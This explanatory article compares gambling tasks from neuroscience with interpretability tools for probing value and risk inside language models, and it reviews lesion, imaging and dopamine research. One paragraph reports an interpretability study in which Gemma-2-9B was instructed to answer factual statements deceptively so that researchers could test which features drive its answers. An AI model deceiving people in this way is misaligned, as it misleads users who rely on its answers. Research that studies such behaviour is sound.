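# Gambling tasks from neuroscience as guides to value and risk inside AI models

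## Three gambling tasks and the tools for looking inside a language model

Gambling tasks are short games with hidden odds that psychologists and neuroscientists use to study how people and animals learn which choices are rewarded. The games are simple enough for researchers to calculate what a player who learns from experience should expect after each move, then look for brain activity that rises and falls with that expectation. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can play the same games because a deck of cards or a slot machine is easy to describe in a written prompt. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is one study that tested models this way. Models also have an advantage as subjects because experimenters can record every number a model computes and change any of those numbers during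 a game. Can tasks built to locate reward processing in brains also show where and how a model represents value, the reward it expects from a choice, and risk, the spread of outcomes around that expectation?

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, devised this card game for patients who did well on intelligence tests but made bad decisions in life. The player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and four decks that look alike, and turns over one card at a time from any deck. The experimenter explains that the goal is to make as much profit on the loan as possible and that the player may switch decks at any time, but not that the game stops after 100 cards. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, which the player discovers only after turning over the card.

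Decks A and B pay $100 a card and decks C and D pay $50, but A and B also carry larger penalties. Ten cards from either A or B bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, while ten from either C or D bring in $500 and cost $250. A and B are therefore the bad decks, and C and D the good ones. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* gives the schedule card by card, in enough detail to run the opening of the game.

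| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Won | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350, on cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | $1,250 on card 9 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | $50 each on cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | $250 on card 10 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

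The usual score is the number of cards from C and D minus the number from A and B. A positive score means that the player has found the good decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the lower front of the brain, mostly fail to find them. Human players have to rely on a rough sense of which decks are dangerous, because they can't keep exact totals. Bechara and colleagues asked healthy volunteers with superior memory and high IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they could not state the net result of each deck.

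However, the score does not separate decks that punish often (A and C) from decks that punish rarely (B and D), so a player who dislikes frequent losses will favour B and D and score near zero. Many healthy people play this way. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) describes a pool of 394 healthy people, of whom 139 took at least 65% of their cards from B and D, while only 54 took that share from the good decks. Anyone who gives the task to a person or a model should therefore keep the counts for each deck.

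### Probabilistic reversal learning

In this task, the player chooses between two options, one that wins on 80% of trials and one that wins on 20%, until the odds swap without any signal. *Comparable roles for serotonin in rats and humans* (Luo, Kanen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for people in which the player picks one of two images on a touchscreen 80 times. After each pick, the word CORRECT or WRONG appears with a high or low tone, and the odds swap after the fortieth trial. Rats choose between two lit openings to earn food pellets. Their odds swap after every eight correct choices in a row, so faster learners go through more reversals in a session.

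The task is hard because a single loss is weak evidence that the better option has changed. That option loses one time in five anyway, and a player who abandons it after every loss earns less. Two losses in a row are stronger evidence, since they happen 4% of the time with an option that wins at 80% and 64% of the time with one that wins at 20%. Researchers therefore track how often a player repeats a choice after a win (win-stay) and how often the player switches after a loss (lose-shift). A high lose-shift rate suggests overreaction. The opposite failing is perseveration, which means continuing to choose an option after it has stopped being the better one. *Utility of Machine-Learning Approaches to Identify Behavioral Markers for Substance Use Disorders* measures perseveration as the unbroken run of wrong choices immediately after the swap, and excludes players who never made eight correct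 choices in a row beforehand. The exclusion matters because wrong choices after the swap only show perseveration if the player had learned the original rule.

### Slot machines and near-misses

A slot machine offers the player nothing to learn, so it can isolate something the other two tasks cannot. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) uses a simple machine with two reels, each showing six icons. The player, or on some trials the computer, picks an icon on the left reel. The right reel then spins and slows to a stop with one icon on the payline, the line that decides the result.

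If the chosen icon lands on the payline, the player wins £0.50. If it stops one position away, it is a near-miss, and anything further off is a full miss. With six possible stops, wins make up one sixth of trials, near-misses one third and full misses half. On the more familiar three-reel machine, two matching symbols would count as a near-miss.

On a slot machine, near-misses and full misses both pay nothing, and neither changes the odds of the next spin. So if a player, a brain region or a network responds differently to the two, the payout cannot explain the difference. In archery or darts, by contrast, a near-miss is informative because it suggests that the player's aim is improving.

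### Value and prediction error

To put a number on what a player expects, researchers turn to reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards alone. The value of an action, written Q, is the reward the agent expects from it. After each trial the agent compares what it received with what it expected, and moves the value part of the way towards the result:

Q ← Q + αδ, where δ = R − Q

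R is the reward, δ is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one result shifts the value. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Woo, Balaji and Soltani, 2025) applies this rule to reversal learning, with R equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Both options start at 0.50, and only the chosen option's value changes. Suppose the first choice wins and α is 0.2. Then δ = 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, and the new value is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.60. If the same option loses on the next trial, δ is −0.60 and the value drops to 0.48. The loss shifts the value more than the win did because the win had raised the agent's expectation.

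A rule called softmax turns values into choices, favouring the option with the higher value without always picking it. With two options valued at Q₁ and Q₂, the probability of choosing the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q₁ − Q₂))). If the values are 0.60 and 0.50 and β is 5, that probability is about 62%. A larger β makes the agent follow its values more strictly, and a β of zero makes it choose at random. Luo and colleagues add a term for "stickiness", the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome. Without that term, a player who repeats choices out of habit can look like one who learns slowly.

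The Iowa task needs another step because its outcomes are sums of money, and an average of dollars doesn't reflect how a player feels about losing them. The model that Steingroever and colleagues examine turns each net result into a utility. It raises the amount to a power between 0 and 1, so that a loss ten times larger hurts less than ten times as much, and multiplies losses by a loss-aversion weight. The utility then replaces R in the update. For example, if we divide the dollar amounts by 100, take square roots and count losses double, ten cards from deck A add up to about −6.9 and ten from deck B to about +2.2, although both sets of cards lose exactly $250 overall. A player with these utilities would find deck B attractive, which is one possible explanation for why so many people prefer rare losses.

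So far each trial stands alone. In longer games a move can matter for where it leads as much as for what it pays, and the general form of the prediction error, the temporal-difference or TD error, covers both:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the value of a situation, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. γ can also be read as the chance that the game continues. If γ = 0.9 and a player moves from a position worth 0.50 to one worth 0.80 without being paid, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 0.80) − 0.50 = 0.22. The error is positive because the move turned out better than expected, even though it paid nothing. When the game ends with the reward, there is no next position, so the error is just the reward minus the expectation. Q-learning, a widely used method, values actions instead of situations. It replaces V with Q and assumes that the agent will take the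 best available action next.

Neuroscientists care about this formula because of dopamine. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, recounts how Schultz and colleagues found in 1997 that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire according to the difference between expected and actual value. In simulations, the TD error first occurs at the reward and, with practice, moves back to the events that predict it. The recordings showed a similar pattern. Later work has complicated this account, and some theorists now link dopamine to errors about movement and salience as well. Still, researchers found a recognisable form of a quantity from a learning rule inside a brain, which explains the hope behind the studies of language models.

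### Recording and changing what a model computes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. A transformer, the standard design, passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers that it computes on the way are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the residual stream as a shared channel: at each token position there is a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. In one layer, an attention module brings in information from other positions and a second module, the MLP, transforms what is there, so that

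new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

The vector at any depth is the original token plus everything earlier layers have added, so it is a natural place to look for value. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) searched these vectors in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in the vector for each token.

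A probe is a simple model, often a weighted sum, that learns to predict a quantity from activations. A researcher looking for value would record the residual stream before each choice, compute Q for the same trial with the update rule, fit the probe's weights on some of the games and test them on the rest. The weights also form a direction in activation space along which the network may represent value.

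Probes need labels, so they find only what the researcher has chosen to look for. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity (2026)* contrasts them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which need no labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, with a penalty for using many at once. Because only a few features are active at a time, a feature often matches a recognisable concept, which the raw coordinates seldom do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B model. Its reconstructions are good but inexact, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original activations, so the SAE misses some of what the network computes.

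The remaining tools change activations instead of reading them. In steering, the experimenter adds a direction to the residual stream, scaled by a chosen strength, and checks whether the output shifts. To find the direction, experimenters often average the activations over examples of one behaviour, such as risky bets, and subtract the average over examples of the opposite behaviour. Barez and colleagues regard a consistent shift as evidence that the direction influences behaviour. They also warn that a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another, and that an added vector can produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network would never use on its own.

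Ablation is the counterpart of a brain lesion. The experimenter sets a feature to zero, or subtracts its contribution from the residual stream, and lets the model continue running. Clamping, a variant, holds the feature at a fixed value. Both methods need a control, usually ablating an equal number of other features, since almost any damage may make a network play worse.

Activation patching needs two runs of the model, for example on two prompts that record the same game except that the last card won in one and lost in the other. The experimenter copies the activations at one layer and position from the winning run into the losing run. If the model then chooses as it does after a win, the activations at that layer and position carry the effect of the outcome. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts (2026)*, a study of how models interpret computer code, cautions that the pair of prompts,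 the size of the patch and the measure of behaviour can all change the result.

### Information that is present and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that a quantity can be extracted from the activations, but not that the network uses it. This distinction is especially important in gambling tasks because the prompt usually lists every earlier choice and its result, and Q is a function of exactly that record. A network that only carried the record forward, without computing a value, could still give a good probe most of the information it needs. *Before the Choice (2026)*, on how language models represent future options, recommends measuring how much a baseline can reconstruct from the input alone before crediting the network with anything more. It also cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found high probe accuracy for properties that a model did not need for its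 task.

One remedy is to remove the information and see what happens. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence (2026)* summarises the best-known version, amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues deleted the directions that encode a property and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. They found that how well a probe could read a property was uncorrelated with how much the property mattered to the task.

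Tiwari and colleagues applied the idea to SAE features. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False". They then ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth in the model's activations and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

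Some of that difference comes from the design, because the shared features had already passed a test of influence on the answer. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap narrowed to about 12% against 8.5%, so the features ranked highly only by the probe did have some effect on the answer. But they changed the probe's reading far more than the shared features did, and a researcher who relied on the probe alone would have picked them as the important ones.

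A search for value that relies on probes can also miss where value affects a model's choices. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions that held the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer.

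### The recipe that brain and model studies share

Studies of brains and language models mostly follow the same procedure. The researcher records a subject's choices and fits a learning model to them by finding the learning rate and other settings that make those choices most probable. The researcher then runs the fitted model through the same trials to get a value and a prediction error for each one, and looks for signals inside the subject that track these two series.

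In brain imaging, this is called model-based fMRI. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. The model-based approach is appealing, according to O'Doherty, Hampton and Kim (2007) in *Model-based fMRI and its application to reward learning and decision making*, because it can suggest how a brain region carries out a process, while older methods could only show which region was involved.

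Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, tested how much the result depends on the fit. They showed that the effect estimated from a wrong series equals the true effect multiplied by the correlation between that series and the right one. They then reanalysed two existing experiments with learning rates from 0.01 to 1, and found that even gross errors in the rate hardly changed the neural results. This means researchers can locate a signal without an accurate rate, but it also makes it harder to tell what the signal is.

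In the reversal task, once the value of the better option has settled near 0.8, every win produces an error of about 0.2 and every loss an error of about −0.8, so the prediction error tracks wins and losses. A brain region or an SAE feature that responds only to the outcome would therefore look like a prediction-error signal. The outcome and the prediction error can be told apart only when expectations change, which is a good reason to use games with reversals. Demircan and colleagues likewise trained their autoencoders partly on games in which the rewards or the rules of movement changed midway.

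The last step is to disturb the signal and see how behaviour changes. With brains, researchers rely on injuries, drugs and, in animals, surgery. Luo and colleagues altered serotonin in people and rats, then refitted the learning model to see which of its parameters had changed. With a language model, researchers can alter a single feature. Demircan and colleagues fitted Q-learning to Llama's choices, picked out the SAE features that correlated best with the TD error, and set them to zero or clamped them while the model played. For comparison, they switched off the features that correlated least. If disturbing the best-correlated features makes the model play worse and choose less like a Q-learner, while switching off the others does not harm its play, then the model was using the signal.

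## What brain damage and brain imaging showed about the Iowa task and reversal learning

The Iowa Gambling Task, a card game, grew out of the case of a patient, E.V.R., who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. He often decided against his own interest and did not learn from the results. Yet Bechara and colleagues report that his intellect and memory were intact. He also scored perfectly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed. No existing test could detect his impairment, and the Iowa task was an attempt to build one that could.

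### Patients who kept returning to the bad decks

E.V.R. and six similar patients played the game in the 1994 experiment, alongside 44 healthy people aged 20 to 79. Everyone began by trying all four decks and leaning towards A and B. The healthy players then moved to C and D and went back only occasionally, while the patients kept returning to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain scored like the healthy group, although several had memory problems, so brain damage in general did not explain the result. E.V.R. played again a month later, 24 hours after that, and once more after six months without ever improving, whereas healthy players who repeated the game did improve.

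The difference between the groups was large, but Bechara and colleagues chose patients from a registry who had both a lesion in the relevant brain area and a documented history of abnormal decisions. The experiment therefore shows that people with both do badly at the game. It cannot show how often the lesion alone would lead to a bad score.

Bechara and colleagues considered three reasons why the patients might prefer decks A and B. The $100 payments might attract them so strongly that no penalty could outweigh them, the penalties might not affect them, or they might ignore the future, good or bad. To test these explanations, the team built a variant in which the penalty came immediately and the reward came later. The patients responded more to the immediate penalty than to the delayed reward, which counts against insensitivity to punishment. In the original game, they also avoided a deck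 for a few cards after a heavy loss, as healthy players did, but then went back to it. The team settled on the third explanation and called it "myopia" for the future, although the results from the variant were still unpublished.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, pointed out that nothing in the Iowa task is delayed, which is a problem for this account. The payment and any penalty arrive together, and taking a card from deck A does not cause a loss later. On average, the next card loses $25 if it comes from A or B and gains $25 if it comes from C or D. So a player who cared only about the next card, with a discount factor γ of zero, should still learn to pick C and D.

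### Skin conductance and the somatic marker hypothesis

Bechara and colleagues also used Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis to explain what the patients lacked. According to this hypothesis, the body reacts emotionally to good and bad outcomes, and the reaction (or the brain's representation of it) returns when the person considers the same option again. It marks the option as attractive or dangerous, sometimes before the person is aware of any reason. On this account, patients with ventromedial damage can still imagine what might happen, but the imagined outcomes carry no such mark and so don't guide the choice.

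The main evidence came from skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is used to measure arousal. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) measured it in 7 patients with prefrontal damage and 12 people for comparison. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) recorded players' choices and skin conductance during the game. They stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every 10, to ask players what they knew and felt about it.

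Healthy players had larger skin responses before taking a card from a bad deck than from a good one, apparently before they could explain how the decks differed. The patients developed no such responses, and some kept choosing from the bad decks even though they could say which ones were bad. Bechara and colleagues concluded that nonconscious biases guide people towards good choices before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without these biases. However, Maia and McClelland note that the original evidence for healthy players choosing well before they had even a hunch was not statistically significant.

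The original game can't be used to determine whether the stronger skin responses before decks A and B track low value or high risk, because the bad decks are also the riskier ones. Over the first ten cards, the standard deviation of the net result per card is about $135 for deck A and $375 for deck B, against $25 for deck C and $75 for deck D.

Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the payoffs so that the good decks, rather than the bad ones, had the larger spread. Players still preferred the good decks, but their skin responses were now larger before choosing from those decks, which suggests that skin conductance had followed risk all along. Bechara and the Damasios replied that the response might reflect a bad feeling in the original game and a good one in the modified game. Maia and McClelland answered that, in that case, players could not use skin conductance alone to choose a deck, and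 that the Iowa group had not produced evidence of another bodily signal that could guide the choice.

### How much healthy players know

Maia and McClelland also suspected that the 1997 interviews had missed much of what players knew. Bechara and colleagues had asked only broad questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." People answering such questions often leave out things they are unsure of. So Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game, and asked another 20 the original questions.

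The questionnaire asked students to rate each deck, to name the one deck they would keep if they could draw from no other, and to estimate each deck's payment, number of losses in ten cards and average loss. These estimates imply a net result for each card:

expected net = payment − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A student who had worked out deck B exactly would answer $100, one loss and $1,250, which gives −$25 a card.

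Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Early in the game, the bad decks have given better results, and students can judge only by the results they have seen. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average result for that student so far.

At every checkpoint, including the first, most students could identify one of their best decks by every measure. They tended to report the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Almost all students who were choosing well also gave figures that would justify the choice. Apart from a few early cases that looked like chance, only two students chose well at some checkpoint while both sets of figures pointed to the wrong decks. One had played at random for most of the game, and the other explained in words what her figures did not show.

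Asking players detailed questions might teach them to pay attention to what they are asked about. The two groups of students did not differ significantly in how many cards they took from the good decks, which is some evidence against this, but with 20 people in each group only a fairly large effect would have been detectable.

A harder problem, which Maia and McClelland acknowledge, is that students may know the answer when asked but not use it when they choose. A probe on a language model's activations has the same limit, since it can find information that the model doesn't use. Maia and McClelland suggested giving players a second task that occupies working memory, which should do little harm to their play if nonconscious learning guides their choices.

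Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the experiment, without patients or skin conductance measurements. The objection is fair, because the most striking result of the 1997 study was that some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. But a lesion that cut the link between conscious knowledge and action would produce the same pattern, with or without somatic markers.

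The argument has continued since. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports the defence that critics wrongly assume somatic markers are always unconscious or replace reasoning. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that the brain must evaluate an outcome before the body can react to it, so it is unclear why the decision should depend on the bodily reaction. The hypothesis may survive in a weaker form, in which bodily reactions contribute to some decisions, but the Iowa task no longer gives good evidence that they guide players before the players know which decks are better.

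### Reshuffling the decks

If the patients were not short-sighted and the skin responses were ambiguous, something else had to explain the bad scores. The order of the cards offers a clue. Adding up the payoff schedule gives the running total for a player who takes the same number of cards from each deck:

| Cards taken from each deck | A (bad) | B (bad) | C (good) | D (good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
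| 4 | +$250 | +$400 | +$150 | +$200 |
| 8 | +$150 | +$800 | +$250 | +$400 |
| 10 | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

After four cards from each deck, the two bad decks have earned the player more than the two good ones. Deck B stays far ahead until its ninth card, when a single penalty of $1,250 wipes out everything it has paid. The Iowa task therefore includes a reversal, because to do well a player must first learn that B is good and then drop that preference.

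Fellows and Farah (2005) tested this explanation by changing only the order of the cards within each deck, so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage, who do badly on the original game, played this version about as well overall as healthy people. The result fits a specific problem with giving up a choice that used to pay. A general inability to weigh penalties against rewards would not easily explain it, because the reshuffled game still requires the player to do that.

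Experiments on reversal learning support the same conclusion. In 1994, Rolls and colleagues showed patients with damage to the lower frontal lobe one of two patterns at a time on a touchscreen. Patients gained a point for touching one pattern and lost a point for touching the other, until the rule swapped. They could say the rule had changed, but they kept responding as before. Fellows and Farah found in 2003 that patients whose damage was confined to the ventromedial region learned the first rule normally and had trouble only after the swap. In both studies, patients with worse reversal learning also had more trouble in daily life.

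E.V.R.'s perfect score on the Wisconsin test is hard to reconcile with the reversal explanation, because that test also requires the player to abandon a rule that used to work. The explanation can account for his score only if changing one's mind about what pays is a different ability from changing a sorting rule. Glascher (2012) gives some support for this distinction. It compared the location of prefrontal damage with performance on the Iowa task and on tests of mental control, including the Wisconsin test. Decisions about value depended on a network that included the orbitofrontal and ventromedial cortex. Control tasks, including those that require switching, depended on a different network, which included the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface between the two hemispheres.

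### One score with many causes

Even so, a poor Iowa score does not show which brain region is damaged. According to *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task*, researchers have also found poor performance after damage to the amygdala, the striatum and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The dorsolateral finding conflicts with the 1994 experiment, where some of the nine comparison patients had damage in that region and the group scored normally. *Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex* (2002) compared patients with orbitofrontal, dorsolateral, dorsomedial and large frontal lesions on the Iowa task and two newer tasks meant to separate its components. Maia and McClelland cite this study and the work of Fellows and Farah as evidence that dorsolateral damage alone can lower the score. They suggest that the task may depend on working memory,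 which helps a player keep track of the four decks.

A low score could thus come from a weak memory for past cards, a strong reaction to frequent losses, slow learning, or reluctance to leave a deck that started well. Healthy people differ in these ways too, and few of the players that Steingroever and colleagues describe clearly preferred the good decks. Yet according to *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, researchers treat it as a sign of impairment if a player doesn't come to prefer at least one of the $50 decks within 100 draws, and the task is sold as a clinical assessment. A player who favours B and D can meet this standard despite a score near zero.

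The reshuffled game is more informative than the original score because it changes only the order of the cards. Memory load, payments and penalties stay the same, so a change in a patient's relative performance points to that order. Tomb and colleagues used the same strategy when they gave the good decks a wider spread. Both experiments needed only new decks, and each ruled out an interpretation that more data from the original game could not have.

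### The fibres that pass through orbitofrontal cortex

The evidence on reversal learning also had to be corrected, because of how surgeons had made the lesions. For decades, the standard view was that the orbitofrontal cortex, next to the ventromedial region, lets an animal change its choices when rewards change. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes an early experiment in which macaques learned which of two pictures led to a reward, and the experimenters then switched the reward to the other picture. Normal monkeys adjusted quickly, and faster with each new switch, while monkeys without an orbitofrontal cortex took much longer and hardly improved with practice.

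Such results led to two theories, one that the orbitofrontal cortex inhibits the old response and another that it keeps the value of each option up to date. Either would explain slow reversals, so researchers could not use the reversal task to choose between them.

Most of the classic monkey experiments had removed the cortex by suction, which can also tear nerve fibres that pass through or near the area, connecting other regions. An injected toxin such as ibotenic acid kills the local neurons but leaves passing fibres intact. In *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating* (2013), Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues used such toxins to destroy an estimated 77% of the orbitofrontal cortex, on average, in seven macaques. They compared these animals with 12 unoperated monkeys, and with three monkeys from earlier work that had suction lesions of similar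 size in the same place.

Each monkey chose between two objects, one of which covered half a peanut. Once it chose correctly on at least 28 of 30 trials one day and 24 of 30 the next, the experimenters moved the peanut to the other object, for a total of nine switches. The monkeys with toxin lesions adjusted as quickly as the unoperated ones, while those with suction lesions made many more errors. The two kinds of lesion also differed in their effect on fear. Monkeys normally hesitate to reach past a toy snake for food, and suction lesions abolish this hesitation, but the monkeys with toxin lesions were as wary as the unoperated ones.

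Rudebeck and colleagues had included a third task, and its results counter the objection that the toxin had simply done too little damage. The monkeys learned 60 pairs of objects, with one food under half of the rewarded objects and a different food under the other half. The experimenters then let each monkey eat as much as it wanted of one food, and offered it a choice between objects that covered the two foods. Unoperated monkeys shifted towards the objects that covered the food they had not just eaten. Both lesion groups shifted less than the unoperated monkeys, and by similar amounts. The toxin had evidently done important damage, because the monkeys had lost the ability to connect an object with the current value of the food beneath it.

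To test the fibre explanation, the team used suction to remove a strip of cortex only 3 mm wide from the back of the orbitofrontal area in three monkeys from the experiment. Despite having practised the task before, these monkeys then had about as much trouble with reversals as monkeys that had lost the whole region. They also reached readily past a moving toy snake. Removing the strip had reproduced the classic deficits, although destroying most of the region's neurons had not.

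In *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage* (2024), Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues looked for the fibres responsible. They removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction on one side of the brain in three macaques and compared the two hemispheres. On the damaged side, the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex had less of an enzyme that marks fibres carrying acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. The striatum, which gets most of its acetylcholine from local cells, showed no such difference. This makes the anterior cingulate a plausible source of the reversal problem. The experiment did not test behaviour, because damage to one side rarely has lasting effects in monkeys, so it does not show whether the loss of acetylcholine slows reversals.

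The fibres, too, may be only part of the explanation. *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* reports brain scans of nine macaques before and after they learned reversal tasks, with two comparison groups of ten. Grey matter changed most prominently in the posterior orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring insula, close to where Rudebeck and colleagues cut their strip. It also changed in the lateral orbitofrontal, cingulate and lateral prefrontal cortex. Some neurons at that back edge may therefore matter for reversals, as part of a network that spans much of the frontal lobe.

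Damage to white matter also complicates the explanation of the Iowa task. Strokes, tumours and surgery in people damage white matter along with cortex, and the fibres near the orbitofrontal cortex follow a similar course in humans and macaques. Fellows and Farah's patients had trouble with reversals, and the results with reshuffled decks link that trouble to their Iowa scores. Neither result proves that the loss of ventromedial neurons caused the trouble. In any system with shared pathways, an intervention at one place can change behaviour by cutting off information that another part uses.

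### Error signals from dopamine neurons and prefrontal cortex

Lesions can show that a region, or something that runs through it, is necessary, but not what its neurons compute. The most influential result on what neurons compute about reward comes from recordings in monkeys that received juice after a signal. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) found that the firing of dopamine neurons resembles the TD error, δ.

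A numerical example shows how δ matches the firing of dopamine neurons. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1. Before the monkey has learned anything, the juice is unexpected, so δ at the juice is 1 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire a burst. After training, the monkey expects the juice once the signal appears, but it still cannot predict the signal. The signal raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 at the signal and 1 − 1 = 0 at the juice, and the burst moves to the signal. If the juice then fails to arrive, δ is 0 − 1 = −1 when it was due, and firing drops below its resting rate.

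The trials where the expected juice didn't arrive are the most informative. A neuron that responded only to juice would not respond on these trials, and one that signalled any kind of surprise would fire more. Firing instead dropped when the juice was due, as a signed prediction error requires. These recordings still show only a correlation, but it is much more specific than a brain region becoming more active after a win.

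*Rapid Rule-Based Reward Reversal and the Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex* reports a related signal in the prefrontal cortex. Brain imaging in people linked activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex to reversal, while the medial orbitofrontal and ventromedial cortex responded to the value of rewards. The paper relates the reversal activity to neurons recorded in macaques doing a very similar task for juice. These "non-reward" neurons respond when an outcome is worse than expected. They are distinct from neurons that respond to expected rewards and from those that respond to expected losses or punishment.

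The people in this study could reverse after a single trial, which an ordinary error-driven learner cannot do. Suppose the value of the old option has settled at 0.80 and that of the other option at 0.20, and the old option now loses every time. With a learning rate of 0.2, the old option's value shrinks by a fifth after each loss and takes seven losses to fall below 0.20. A learner who knows that the options sometimes swap can infer the change after one or two losses and raise the value of the other option without trying it. Both learners would show an error signal at the first loss, but the first would use it only to lower the old option's value, while the second would also treat it as evidence of a swap.

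*Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* examined these two kinds of learning in two macaques that saw five pictures, each worth between one and five drops of juice. When the pictures were new, a model that learned from experience fitted the monkeys' choices better. When the pictures were familiar and the values reversed, a model that inferred the new values from the rule fitted better. The experimenters had given neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex an artificial receptor that let a drug silence them temporarily. The monkeys were worse at both kinds of learning when those neurons were silenced.

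This seems to contradict the 2013 finding, since the method acts on neurons that carry the receptor and should spare fibres that pass through. But the tasks differed: Rudebeck and colleagues used two objects with a reward that was either present or absent, while the later monkeys had to track five different amounts, which depends more heavily on precise values. Time may matter too. A monkey with a permanent lesion can adapt before testing, and Rudebeck and colleagues suggest that the amygdala, the striatum and other parts of the prefrontal cortex can take over reversals when the orbitofrontal cortex is gone. A drug that works within a single session leaves little time for that. So the orbitofrontal cortex may well contribute to reversals in a healthy monkey, even though a monkey can learn to manage without it.

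We can also learn little from the 2013 experiment about reversals with uncertain rewards, because choosing its correct object always earned a reward. A single unrewarded choice was therefore enough to reveal the swap, which isn't true in the probabilistic version. Eldridge and colleagues cite evidence that updating values from the probability of reward depends on the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies further out to the side. Macaques with toxin lesions there can still do the simple object task normally, so the two kinds of reversal learning can depend on different parts of the brain.

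## Near-misses: the evidence from gamblers and a test for models

A near-miss on a slot machine should not change what the player expects from the next spin, unlike an outcome in the Iowa task or reversal learning. A brain or network that values the next spin more highly after a near-miss must therefore be computing something other than its correct value.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near-misses keep people playing. In 1989, Nevada's gaming commission ruled against machines programmed to show more near-misses than chance would produce, according to *The Near Miss Effect and the Framing of Lotteries* (Crystal, 2021).

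### Ratings and brain scans

Clark and colleagues asked 40 volunteers to rate each outcome on a two-reel slot machine. When the volunteers had picked the icon, they found near-misses less pleasant than full misses but were more eager to keep playing after them. When the computer had picked it, near-misses made them less eager to continue.

The team then scanned 15 other people over 180 spins. Near-misses produced a stronger response than full misses in the ventral striatum, a dopamine-rich region deep in the brain, and in the right anterior insula, a fold of cortex that helps sense the state of the body. Both regions also responded to wins, but the team looked for this difference only within areas that responded to wins, so the result does not show that near-misses affect those areas more than others.

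Clark and colleagues think players mistake a near-miss for a sign of growing skill. The ratings fit this explanation, because near-misses made players keener to play only when they had picked the icon themselves. The brain activity fits it less well, because the striatum and insula responded to near-misses no matter who had picked the icon.

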